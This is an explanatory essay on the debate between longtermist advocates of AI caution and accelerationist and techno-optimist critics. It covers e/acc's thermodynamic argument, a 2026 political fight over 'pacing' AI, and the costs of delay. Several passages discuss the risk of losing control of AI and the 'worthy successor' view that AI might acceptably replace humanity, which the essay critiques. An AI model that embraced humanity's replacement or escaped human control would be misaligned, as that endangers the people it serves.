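# Does caution cost too much? Accelerationist and techno-optimist objections to longtermist caution

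## The dispute and the decision behind it

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-run future is a key moral priority. Many longtermists think that artificial intelligence (AI) and some kinds of biological research could bring human history to an early end, so they want companies and governments to slow AI down and restrict the riskiest experiments. Their critics include pseudonymous social media posters, venture capitalists, economists and virologists. These critics argue that caution delays cures by years and creates rules that large companies can afford to follow but small ones cannot. Some also argue that caution could itself endanger the future that longtermists want to protect.

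### Longtermism and existential risk

The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in October 2017 as a less clumsy name for the beliefs of people who worried about the far future. The usual case for the view is that future people matter as much as people alive now, that there could be an enormous number of them, and that some things people do today can predictably change whether those future people exist or how well their lives go.

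Equal concern for later people rules out the common economic practice of shrinking the value of a benefit or harm for each year before it arrives. At a rate of 3% a year, an injury to a child 500 years from now would count for less than a two-millionth of the same injury today. Longtermists think that is absurd. They accept that the near future is easier to influence, but they deny that an injury matters less just because it happens later.

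*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) compares the 5,000 years of recorded history with the time humanity may have left. If humanity lasts as long as a typical mammalian species, it has over 200,000 years to go. The Earth may stay habitable for about a billion more years. If people survived for 1% of that billion years, with about as many living in each century as in the recent past, at least a quadrillion more people would live, roughly 10,000 for every person who has ever existed.

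Predictable influence is harder to establish. Longtermists need actions with effects that are large, lasting and foreseeable. Initials carved in stone last, but they will not matter much. Holding up a stranger's car may change the distant future a great deal by altering which children the driver goes on to have, but nobody can foresee how. Longtermists' main candidate is preventing an existential catastrophe. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic reduction in humanity's potential. The definition includes some futures in which people survive, for example under a totalitarian government that nobody can ever remove.

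Greaves and MacAskill defend a more demanding position, strong longtermism, the view that influencing the long-run future is the most important priority. In *Summary*, Thornley separates two versions of it, one about how valuable our actions are and one about what we ought to do. Plain longtermism leaves much more room than strong longtermism to say that a large benefit to people alive today outweighs a tiny gain in safety. MacAskill has said that "longtermism" on its own should refer to the weaker claim, partly because most people find the stronger one unintuitive.

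These ideas lead to caution because a technology that arrives ten years late deprives people of ten years of its benefits, while one that kills everyone takes away those benefits and everything else that would have followed. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that biological weapons, including engineered pandemics, carry about ten times as much existential risk as nuclear war, runaway climate change, asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics combined. With AI, the main fear is that people will build systems more capable than themselves and lose control of them.

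But longtermism and caution are less closely linked than either side sometimes assumes. Someone who thinks AI has a serious chance of killing everyone this century can want to slow it down for the sake of people already alive, without any view about the far future. A longtermist can also want to go faster. The economist Tyler Cowen, for example, thinks that speeding up economic and technological progress is one of the best ways to improve the long-run future. Showing that longtermism is true or false would therefore not be enough to settle whether to slow AI.

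### Effective altruism

Many longtermists belong to the effective altruism movement, and it is easy to confuse the two. *Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2017) defines the movement as using evidence and reason to work out how to benefit others as much as possible, and acting on the answer. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Beatrice Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. Seventeen people involved in founding the Centre for Effective Altruism chose the movement's name on 3 December 2011, as MacAskill recounts in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*.

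Effective altruism is a project, while longtermism is a claim about what matters. Someone can be a longtermist without joining anything or giving money to anyone, and effective altruists who doubt that anyone can steer the far future may give all their money to malaria prevention. Malaria and farm animal welfare were prominent causes as effective altruism grew in the 2010s. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that AI safety has more recently become a major focus for parts of the movement, especially longtermists.

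Effective altruists have not simply opposed AI, either. Open Philanthropy, a funder with ties to the movement and now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. According to Nolan and Forlini, many adherents work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believe AI could do great good as well as great harm.

### The critics

*The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes the argument over AI as a debate among many competing ideologies. The objections to longtermist caution also come from competing ideologies, with at least five groups objecting to different things.

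The broadest complaint comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement to develop technology, above all AI, as fast as possible. It began in May 2022 with a Twitter post by "Beff Jezos", a pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon. Its name is a jab at effective altruism, as The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* explains. Its members object that fear will paralyse the people who could make new technology go well, because they think people learn to handle a technology only by building it. Verdon and another founder have repeatedly said that they support efforts to align AI with human welfare but oppose letting fear guide innovation.

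Techno-optimism is the wider belief that technological growth is the main source of human welfare and that governments should rarely hold it back. Its best-known advocates are investors. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) names Marc Andreessen, who heads a large venture capital firm, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator. Their distinctive objection is that safety rules harm competition, because small companies cannot absorb the cost. They accuse those who warn of catastrophe of being a front for companies that want to crush their rivals. Regulation that comes to serve the firms it regulates is known as regulatory capture. These investors make their fortunes when technology succeeds, which is a good reason to check their argument carefully but does not refute it.

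Progress and abundance writers worry more about institutions. In 2019 Cowen and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, called for a new field of study on how societies advance, and a "progress" movement formed around the idea. The related abundance movement wants to change rules so that people can build more housing, energy and infrastructure and do more science. Both object to procedures that make it easy to block projects. Their supporters need not oppose tests of AI models, and a person could want both faster permits for power lines and slower AI development. But many of them are suspicious of any new body with the power to cause delays.

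Followers of the philosopher Karl Popper attack the reasoning behind longtermist caution. They are fallibilists, who hold that all knowledge is conjecture open to correction. What people will know in a century depends on discoveries nobody has made yet, so they think any probability of extinction is a guess. They would rather protect a society's ability to solve problems and correct its errors. In *against longtermism* (2020), Vaden Masrani criticizes Greaves and MacAskill on these grounds and accuses them of telling people to ignore any consequences within the next 100 to 1,000 years. The accusation is close to accurate, though Greaves and MacAskill still let near-term effects decide between options whose long-run effects are about equally good. Many people who have never read Popper share Masrani's discomfort.

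Practicing life scientists have the narrowest objection, and in some ways the most practical one. Many accept that a few experiments with dangerous pathogens should not go ahead. But they argue that loosely worded restrictions also cover ordinary research, including work on vaccines and outbreak tracking, and that the people who write the rules seldom have to run a laboratory under them.

Someone can hold one of these objections without holding the others. A virologist who thinks the limits on pathogen research are badly designed may still want AI companies to slow down. A Popperian may object to every forecast of doom but have no opinion about start-ups.

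### Is the delay worth it?

When someone proposes delaying a technology, a legislator, funder or voter may have to decide whether the risk the delay would remove outweighs the benefits lost.

Most people on the cautious side agree that caution means giving up some benefits. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, lost his father to a disease that became curable a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for building AI more slowly but accepts that not building it would deprive humanity of its benefits.

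A common way to compare the two sides is expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, a new technology would save one million lives a year, and a proposal would delay it by one year. If developers go ahead now, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the technology kills all eight billion people alive, which gives eight million expected deaths, even though the most likely number by far is zero. Waiting would certainly lose one million lives, and whether it is justified depends on how much the extra year of work reduces the risk.

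| Choice | Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths from catastrophe | Deaths from waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 10 in 10,000 | 8 million | none | 8 million |
| Wait, and the risk halves | 5 in 10,000 | 4 million | 1 million | 5 million |
| Wait, and the risk falls by a tenth | 9 in 10,000 | 7.2 million | 1 million | 8.2 million |

Waiting is better if it halves the risk but worse if it cuts the risk by only a tenth. It breaks even when it lowers the absolute risk by 1 in 8,000, because an eight-thousandth of eight billion is one million.

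If we also count the quadrillion people who might live later, a million people still die because of the year's delay, but the break-even reduction in risk drops to about one in a billion. Almost any delay that makes people even slightly safer then looks worthwhile, which is why longtermists find the argument powerful and their critics distrust it. No one can measure a change in risk that small, or even be sure that the delay lowers the risk rather than raising it.

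A person who wants to judge a real proposal has to replace the invented figures, or else explain why this is the wrong sum to do. That means working through seven questions, roughly in this order:

1. What is growth for? The example counts lives, which assumes that technology is good because of what it does for people. Someone who values the growth of intelligence or civilisation in itself may want to count something else.
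2. Whose lives count? On a person-affecting view, in the sense used here, only the interests of people who already exist count, so the stakes are the eight billion. On an impersonal view everyone who might come to exist counts too. The example shows how much hangs on the choice.
3. What does the delay cost? This depends on how much good the technology would do and how soon, and also on how many people would die in the meantime from other causes that it could have prevented.
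4. How reliable is the forecast of the risk? A figure like 1 in 1,000 might come from a long record of similar cases, or from a few experts' hunches about something that has never happened.
5. Would slowing down lower the risk? Extra time helps only if someone uses it well. If less careful developers catch up in the meantime, the delay could make things worse.
6. Who gains? A rule that reduces risk may also protect the companies that asked for it, and a campaign against the rule may protect the companies that paid for the campaign.
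7. What else could be done? Even a delay that beats going ahead at full speed may lose to a cheaper measure, such as speeding up the technologies that protect people.

Answering one question can make others less pressing. For instance, if slowing down would not change the risk, there is no need to agree on how many future people count.

### The dispute in late 2026

Philosophers and technologists had been having this argument for years when it reached the centre of American politics in September 2026. On 12 September Amodei called on AI companies to slow the rate at which their models gain capabilities. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the idea within nine hours. Amodei calls it pacing, which slows capability gains without stopping them, as distinct from a pause, which would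 stop some AI development for a time. Sacks replied that unless OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down voluntarily, people would know it was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season "psyop". Two days later President Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax, according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), and argued that any slowdown would squander America's lead over China. That same week the Defense Department attacked effective altruism in a post that read "Americanism, not effective altruism". Scribner notes that Amodei, whose essay had set off the week's argument, has never identified as an effective altruist, so the label fitted its targets only loosely.

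## What "decel" means and who is called one

"Decel" is short for "decelerationist". Accelerationists use it as an insult for anyone who wants technology slowed. In debates about AI, they apply it to people who want very different things, from a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI to a rule that companies publish their safety tests.

### From Twitter to Washington

The word spread with e/acc, and some of its first targets worked in the technology industry. The New Atlantis described a decel as someone with a passive, overly cautious approach to the future, typically an employee of a large technology company who chased promotions instead of building anything new. The complaint was about temperament as much as policy, and it did not follow party lines. In an informal Twitter poll, e/acc supporters split about evenly between left and right.

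By late 2023 AI had become the main subject. In *The Automation Race*, Roose described a San Francisco nightclub party under a banner reading "Accelerate or Die". Roose wrote that the movement's members had bonded over scorn for "decels" and "doomers", meaning people who worry about AI safety and regulators who want to slow AI down.

"Doomer" came from an online subculture of people who had lost hope over problems such as peak oil and overpopulation. In the AI debate it means someone who expects the technology to end in catastrophe. Accelerationists often use it interchangeably with "decel", which means someone who wants AI slowed. But a person can expect disaster and think that slowing down is hopeless, or want AI slowed only to protect jobs.

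People with no connection to AI safety were later called "decels" too. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* called Donald Trump one and mocked accelerationists for damaging their own cause. In September 2026, however, Basu described Trump as an AI accelerationist from the start.

Critics of e/acc use labels too. Peter Park, an AI researcher at MIT, told Roose that e/acc was a dangerous ideology "inspired by replacing humanity with AI". Its founders had invited this criticism by writing that they wanted to create "next-generation lifeforms", though they also say they support aligning AI with human welfare. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who called e/acc's supporters "absolutely bonkers", is just as critical of longtermists. With the philosopher Émile Torres, Gebru proposed the acronym TESCREAL, which groups longtermism and effective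 altruism with transhumanism and several other philosophies popular in Silicon Valley.

### Six different proposals

People whom accelerationists call decels support at least six kinds of policy:

- A permanent ban would forbid anyone from ever building some kind of AI, usually superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Some safety groups want an immediate halt to all work on superintelligence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), though a halt need not be permanent.
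- A conditional pause would stop work only if others stop too, or until developers meet some test. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* gives the example of protesters who want chief executives to commit to pausing if everyone else does. The best-known pause proposal had a time limit instead. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop developing systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
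- Pacing, Amodei's proposal, would only slow capability gains.
- Licensing would require developers to get permission before they train or release a model. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking Trump to examine and approve the most powerful models before release, as Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports.
- Transparency rules and safety standards would let companies build as fast as they like, provided they disclose certain things or take certain precautions. New York's RAISE Act, whose sponsor is the state assemblyman Alex Bores, is an example of safety standards. According to Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Bores became the first target of a super PAC that the AI industry funds.
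- A restriction on one line of research would leave the rest of a field alone. Limits on experiments that could make a pathogen more transmissible or deadly are the usual example.

These policies would differ greatly in how many lives they lose. A permanent ban on the hypothetical technology that would save a million lives a year would lose a million lives every year. A licensing review that delayed its release by one month would lose about 83,000 in total. A rule that companies publish test results they already have might cause no delay. The argument that caution kills people by delaying cures is therefore much stronger against the ban than against the publication rule.

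Accelerationists reasonably reply that one measure leads to another. An office that can approve a model can also reject it, and a government that collects safety reports will be tempted to act on them. The 2023 letter called for a pause, new systems of auditing and regulation, and a government moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. It is fair to ask someone who proposes a mild rule what they would like next. But critics would need to show that this particular rule makes a harsher one more likely, and calling its supporters "decels" does not show that.

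The label also suggests a general dislike of technology, which doesn't fit many of these people well. Dario Amodei wants slower AI development but has repeatedly promoted AI's benefits, especially in medicine. Demis Hassabis endorsed pacing and founded Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to discover drugs. Sam Altman also endorsed pacing, and he has invested heavily in the nuclear fusion company Helion.

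All three sell AI, so their enthusiasm for technology is unsurprising. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who thinks AI may well kill everyone, is perhaps a better example, because he founded a think tank that campaigns against American rules that hold back shipping and housing. Coefficient Giving, the funder that accelerationists most often blame for AI "doomerism", started a fund in 2025 to spend at least $120 million on speeding up economic growth and scientific progress.

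### The campaign of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned in a thread on X that AI companies were gambling with human survival. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that the thread had 173 million views by late that month. Earlier resignations had attracted much less notice. Fortune (2026) points out that when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton quit Google in May 2023, there was no public backlash against AI to build on.

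Trump answered on 14 September with a string of posts that grouped fear of AI with the Russia investigation and his own impeachments. He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson supported him. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and the same day he told technology executives at a conference, over speakerphone, that the robots would not be taking over.

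Other officials attacked effective altruism. The Defense Department's "Americanism" post came from an X account in the name of the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, Scribner reports. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to strong-arm the military, according to Nolan and Forlini. By 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) was describing an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

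A memo then began to circulate inside the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a Trump political adviser from outside the White House staff wrote it. The adviser named Amodei as one of the people who built effective altruism's network and accused the movement's members of putting foreigners before citizens, "shrimp over families" and hypothetical future people before the living. The last charge is a crude form of a real philosophical question about how much people who do not yet exist should count. The others have little to do with AI. Amodei denies being a member of the movement, and Anthropic has tried to distance itself from it.

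David Sacks calls the whole network the "Doomer Industrial Complex", a phrase Fortune (2025) covered in November 2025. He applies it to former Biden officials and organisations with links to effective altruism, and argues that they want rules that would handicap the United States against its competitors. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that, after Coxon's thread, Sacks suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation.

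The worry about losing ground to China is a serious objection to slowing down, but most of the September campaign was about the kind of people who wanted a slowdown.

### Who posted the attacks

To find out where the attacks were coming from, Johnston used AI tools to help search Twitter by keyword, collect over 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the backlash. Johnston then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. One called effective altruism a "doomer cult", another tied AI safety to the "woke left", and a third criticised METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A fourth was an ordinary policy argument that existing liability law could be used instead of new regulation.

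All nine had been around for a long time, and all jumped immediately after Coxon resigned. Johnston concluded that an overlapping web of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives had produced or amplified much of the traffic. The web included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, industry-backed political groups, and the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. Johnston also found heavy posting by people with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who think companies exaggerate AI's dangers to advertise their products.

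The study is good evidence that people with a stake in AI took a large part in the backlash, but much weaker evidence that anyone coordinated it. Hundreds of people who dislike regulation would post more in the week it became front-page news, even without coordinating. Searching for particular attacks also selects the people who make them, so the sample cannot show what share of all criticism of AI safety came from insiders. Johnston did not run the same search on the other side, where a map of the accounts that promoted Coxon's thread might show an equally dense network of safety organisations and their staff.

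Johnston is not neutral either. NonZero Newsletter identifies Johnston with The Midas Project, a watchdog group that has campaigned against OpenAI's conduct and the industry's lobbying. Given that affiliation, readers have reason to want the list of accounts and the search terms, so that someone else can repeat the work. Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to spread warnings about AI, and thinks the charge of running an influence campaign applies to both sides.

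### Who pays for the safety movement

Critics of the AI safety movement also charge that rich donors built it and disguised it as public concern. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon believed in AI doom long before joining OpenAI or Anthropic, and that an organised network helped time and publicise Coxon's resignation. Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear seems sincere.

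Parts of the charge are true. Safety groups have approached popular science presenters, including the hosts of the YouTube channel Veritasium, about making videos on AI risk. Humans First, the conservative group behind the letter that Bannon signed, grew out of talks with two leaders of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* calls Humans First a fake grassroots movement and a "censorship vehicle". The first accusation is partly right, because professional advocates helped start the group. But Bannon and the other signatories chose to sign the letter, and nobody has shown that they didn't mean it. The second accusation bears on their request that models be approved before release. A government with that power could abuse it to control models'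 answers, but that is an objection to licensing itself, regardless of who paid for the campaign.

The sums that critics quote are hard to use. Sacks has spoken of $1 billion, and another figure, $5.9 billion, covers far more than AI safety. A useful total would leave out malaria and animal welfare, and would separate grants for technical research from grants for lobbying. Open Philanthropy's reported grant to OpenAI is a poor example of money spent to slow AI, because OpenAI then helped to start the AI race. By comparison, one pro-AI super PAC has had about $100 million to spend.

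### When motive is evidence

Both sides spend a lot of effort discussing who pays whom. Whether the payments matter depends on what the listener is asked to take on trust.

If anyone can check a speaker's argument, the speaker's motive is irrelevant to whether it is sound. But people often have to rely on a speaker's word, for instance about what an unreleased model did in a test. Then it matters how likely the speaker would be to make the claim if it were false.

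Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. If a company spokesman who would call it safe in almost any circumstances says it is safe, the listener learns very little. Now suppose an engineer calls it dangerous. If the engineer would do so 60% of the time when it is dangerous and 10% of the time when it is not, the listener should raise the estimate to 40%. If the engineer belongs to a campaign and would give the warning 90% of the time when the model is dangerous and 80% of the time when it is not, the estimate should rise only to about 11%.

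This is why Goertzel's point about Coxon is somewhat persuasive. If Coxon already expected catastrophe before working at Anthropic, the resignation is weaker evidence to outsiders of what Coxon saw there. The warning could still be true. Coxon resigned two months before receiving company shares, which is good evidence of sincerity but doesn't show that the warning is right.

Donors also affect which arguments the public hears, and how often, by choosing which researchers to support. Ten organisations that depend on one donor, or ten accounts that one investor pays, should not count as ten independent opinions. But after correcting for this, a listener still has to judge the arguments. Fortune quotes Adelstein, a defender of effective altruism, as saying that a risk should not be dismissed because some wealthy people take it seriously.

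### What the public wants

Public worry about AI is widespread. In a poll of American adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, published on 8 October 2026, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In a *Politico* poll that Nolan and Forlini cite, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

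Neither result shows that most Americans support a particular slowdown. People who think AI is moving too fast may want a pause, job protection, or just less AI in their children's schools. The AP-NORC question on pace didn't mention any downsides of slowing down. Pollsters might get quite different answers if they asked whether to delay the most powerful models by a year, even if that delayed some medical treatments too. The timing also matters, because the survey dates from September, when Coxon's resignation had made AI risk unusually prominent.

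Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. About half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Since about eight in ten rated human control this highly and about half rated innovation this highly, at least about three in ten must have done both.

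## Is growth good in itself? The effective accelerationist argument

The founders of e/acc think the growth of civilisation and intelligence is good in itself, beyond its effect on lives saved and lost, and that the laws of physics show why. Many of their followers hold a simpler view. According to one contributor to *What is up with e/acc*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, most of them just expect new technology to make people's lives longer and better, and see a ban on AI as no different from a ban on penicillin. Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" is the best-known case for this simpler view. The difference matters because the two views can lead to opposite conclusions if AI ever looks likely to replace people.

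### Where e/acc came from

Guillaume Verdon is a Canadian physicist who used to work on quantum computing at Google. In *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview recorded in mid-2026 by the physicist Steve Hsu, Verdon said he had opened the "Beff Jezos" account during the Covid pandemic because he felt watched at work and wanted people to judge his ideas without knowing his job. He met his co-founders in live audio discussions on Twitter. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of one such discussion, Verdon recalled that they had bonded by mocking effective altruists and AI safety. He also said his new outlook had pulled him out of nihilism. He had thought there might be no point to anything if the universe ends in heat death, when no usable energy is left.

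Some of the movement's language is close to religious. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes a post that accuses rivals of trying to build a god in the human image and says e/acc is building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". Verdon founded Extropic, which designs energy-efficient chips for AI, so he stands to gain if the world builds much more AI.

### From heat to capitalism

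The fullest statement of the theory is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), a set of point-form notes published on 10 July 2022. The notes start with free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do useful work. A charged battery has plenty, but almost none is left once that energy has spread through a room as slight warmth. Living things take in free energy as food or sunlight and give off waste heat, which increases entropy, roughly a measure of how spread out energy is.

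The physicist Jeremy England proposed that when an outside source keeps pushing energy through matter, the matter can gradually rearrange itself into forms that are good at absorbing that energy and releasing it as heat, a process he calls dissipative adaptation. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy.

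They then extend the idea from molecules to economies. An organism that copies itself creates more consumers of free energy, so they treat evolution as a special case of England's process. Intelligence does the same job faster, because an animal that notices patterns can find food without waiting for its descendants to evolve better instincts. They suppose that consciousness appears once intelligence passes some threshold. In their view, companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism is a form of intelligence because markets move resources towards those useful to civilisation.

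Jezos and bayeslord base their policy advice mostly on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which they take to say that the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. They infer that a society adapts fastest when people are free to try many different things. In their view, regulators reduce variety and work from crude models and incomplete information. They conclude that people should let the market find uses for a new technology and should help the whole process along, which they call following the "will of the universe".

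The idea of capitalism as an intelligence comes from the British philosopher Nick Land, whom the notes credit in a footnote. In essays from the 1990s, Land described capital as an intelligence that assembles itself out of human society and doesn't need to keep humans around. Verdon is more optimistic about where this leads, but he told Hsu he is still "Landian" in thinking capitalism is literally equivalent to an AI algorithm.

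### Does the physics apply to societies?

The claim about the universe rests on a theorem, published by the physicist Gavin Crooks in 1999, about how likely a process is compared with the same process run backwards. In a small system in contact with surroundings at temperature T, a sequence of events that releases an amount of heat Q is e^(Q/kT) times as likely as the reverse sequence, where k is Boltzmann's constant. If Q is ten times kT, the forward sequence is about 22,000 times as likely. A burning match releases far more heat than that, which is why we never see one unburn.

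A future that burns more energy isn't necessarily more likely. England derived a way to compare two outcomes, but heat is only part of it. The comparison also depends on two conditions that "exponentially favors" leaves out: how much energy each outcome stores and how easily matter can reach it from where it starts. A can of petrol would release a lot of heat if it burned, yet it can sit in a garage for years because nothing lights it.

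The universe also turns free energy into entropy without life, let alone markets. The Earth would convert nearly all the sunlight it absorbs into heat even if nothing lived here, and the Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses. A supporter can fairly reply that only the energy a system captures and uses to keep itself going counts, and Verdon now makes the argument this way. He measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. But then he has chosen to value a particular use of energy, and Crooks's theorem gives no reason to choose that one.

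An economy can also grow without using more energy. The United States used slightly less energy in 2023 than in 2000, although its economy had grown by more than half. Part of the saving came from moving factories abroad, and data centres may reverse the trend. Still, someone who wanted economic growth would judge those years more favourably than someone who wanted energy use to rise.

The arguments against central control are better, and they don't depend on thermodynamics. Officials see only part of what is going on, information gets worse as it passes up a hierarchy, and a corrupt leader can do enormous damage. Economists made similar points long before e/acc. Fisher's theorem gives weaker support, because variety helps a population only when the failures die out and the successes replace them, which can't happen if one experiment kills everybody.

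Hsu objected to Verdon that people who fear AI would accept as much variety as possible if they could remove the small chance of a terrible outcome. Verdon answered that they can't remove it alone, because disruptive inventions come from the same extremes. He compared cautious people to savers who stay out of the stock market and never get rich. The comparison works for investors who can afford to lose. But suppose an investor repeatedly stakes everything on a bet with a 90% chance of tripling the money and a 10% chance of losing it all. Each bet is excellent on average, yet the chance of having anything left after 20 bets is about 12%. A market survives because it ruins only a few of its many investors.

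Verdon also thinks a civilisation that slows down will die anyway, perhaps when an asteroid arrives that it lacks the technology to stop. Over millions of years, that is a good reason to develop the technology. But impacts as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs happen roughly once in 100 million years, so a ten-year delay would add a risk of about 1 in 10 million.

### Does an "ought" follow?

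Even if the physics were right, it would not by itself show that growth is good. A reader who commented under the notes imagined a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines, because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should feed younger living things. The doctor may be right about nutrient cycles, but the woman still has every reason to want the treatment. The doctor infers that something is good from the fact that it happens in nature, a mistake philosophers call the naturalistic fallacy.

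A contributor to *What are some good critiques of e/acc* reports that e/acc supporters don't answer this objection and instead say that fighting the universe is pointless. Verdon similarly told Hsu that people don't have the power to stop progress, so he is at peace with wherever it leads. But if nobody can slow AI down, campaigns to slow it are harmless and e/acc is unnecessary. Verdon plainly thinks governments can slow it, since he says he promoted e/acc to keep them from over-regulating AI. He could reply that the destination is fixed and people can only change how fast they get there, but that wouldn't settle how fast they should go.

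His slogan "accelerate or die" expresses a more ordinary argument, that people, companies and countries that refuse a powerful technology will lose out to those that adopt it. This argument requires only a wish to survive and a reason to think that the winners of the race will survive it, not a belief that the universe has a will. Longtermists who want to slow AI doubt that the winners would survive.

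Verdon also argues that pain and pleasure evolved as rough signals of whether a creature is likely to survive and pass on its genes, so it would be better to aim directly at persistence, which physicists can measure. Suffering, he told Hsu, is "not even an objective thing" in physics. He adds that people who maximise pleasure will end up with slot machines and drugs. That is a serious problem for anyone who thinks pleasure is the only good, but longtermists don't have to think so. And an account of where pain came from doesn't show that it matters only as a signal. When a patient is certain to die within a day, pain is no longer a useful signal about survival, but a nurse still has good reason to relieve it.

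Verdon doesn't consistently apply his own measure either. In the same interview he defended AI by saying it would save, lengthen and improve lives, and he wanted to avoid "unnecessary suffering" along the way.

### Would lifeless machines do?

In one possible future, machines surround the Sun and use all its energy to maintain themselves and build more machines around other stars, but nothing is conscious. In another, people and conscious machines live well on a tenth as much energy. If what matters is capturing free energy and persisting, the first future is better, though most people would think it close to worthless.

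Jezos and bayeslord anticipated this worry and replied that "zombie" intelligences, those without consciousness, would be at an evolutionary disadvantage, so conscious beings would outcompete them. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* reports that Verdon has also said a world with less consciousness would have less value.

Nobody knows whether consciousness helps a system compete. Bacteria have lasted for more than three billion years, probably without it, and companies already buy AI systems for what they can do, whether or not the systems feel anything. The reported remark about value is a larger concession, because if a world is worse for having less consciousness in it, then consciousness is what matters, and energy matters only if it produces consciousness. Anyone who thinks this should want to know whether a given kind of AI is conscious before it takes over the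 solar system.

### AI as a worthy heir

Accelerationists who accept this point can still welcome a future without humans. The worthy-successor view is that if AI systems became conscious and lived better lives than people do, it would be no tragedy for them to inherit the future. Jezos and bayeslord say they have no particular allegiance to biology. They compare a preference for the human form to the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth, and point out that humans would never have existed if every earlier species had been able to prevent its own replacement. Hsu thinks something will have gone badly wrong if an "ape-like thing" is still in charge in the far future.

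The idea of machine heirs is less eccentric than it sounds. Parents don't usually want copies of themselves, and few people would be horrified to learn that their descendants in a million years will be a different species. Someone who counts all future lives equally can hardly exclude a being just because it runs on silicon. Many longtermists would accept digital minds as part of a good future, so they can't dismiss the idea without argument.

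Much depends on how humanity's successors replace it. People might choose a gradual change for themselves, but if AI systems killed eight billion people, those people would lose everything, however good the AI systems' lives were afterwards. The comparison with evolution does not justify such a killing, because Neanderthals had no reason to assist in their own replacement, however pleased modern humans are with the result. Verdon does not propose killing anyone. He wants people and AI to benefit each other, and he expects some people to stay as they are, some to alter their genes with AI's help and some to merge with machines, while purely artificial minds develop alongside them.

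Accelerationists also need a reason to expect humanity's successors to be worthy. The LessWrong commenter who reported Verdon's remark thinks the main disagreement is whether markets make AI systems behave well. Markets restrain companies because dissatisfied customers can leave, but an AI system that no longer needed human customers would not be under that pressure. Competition favours whatever is best at getting and keeping resources, whether or not it is wise or happy. Accelerationists who want a worthy successor therefore have a reason to spend some time finding out what would make one worthy.

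### Andreessen's case from human welfare

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) borrows much of e/acc's vocabulary. He lists Beff Jezos, bayeslord and Land among his "patron saints", and 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* noted that he had "e/acc" in his Twitter handle. But he wants growth because he thinks it is good for people.

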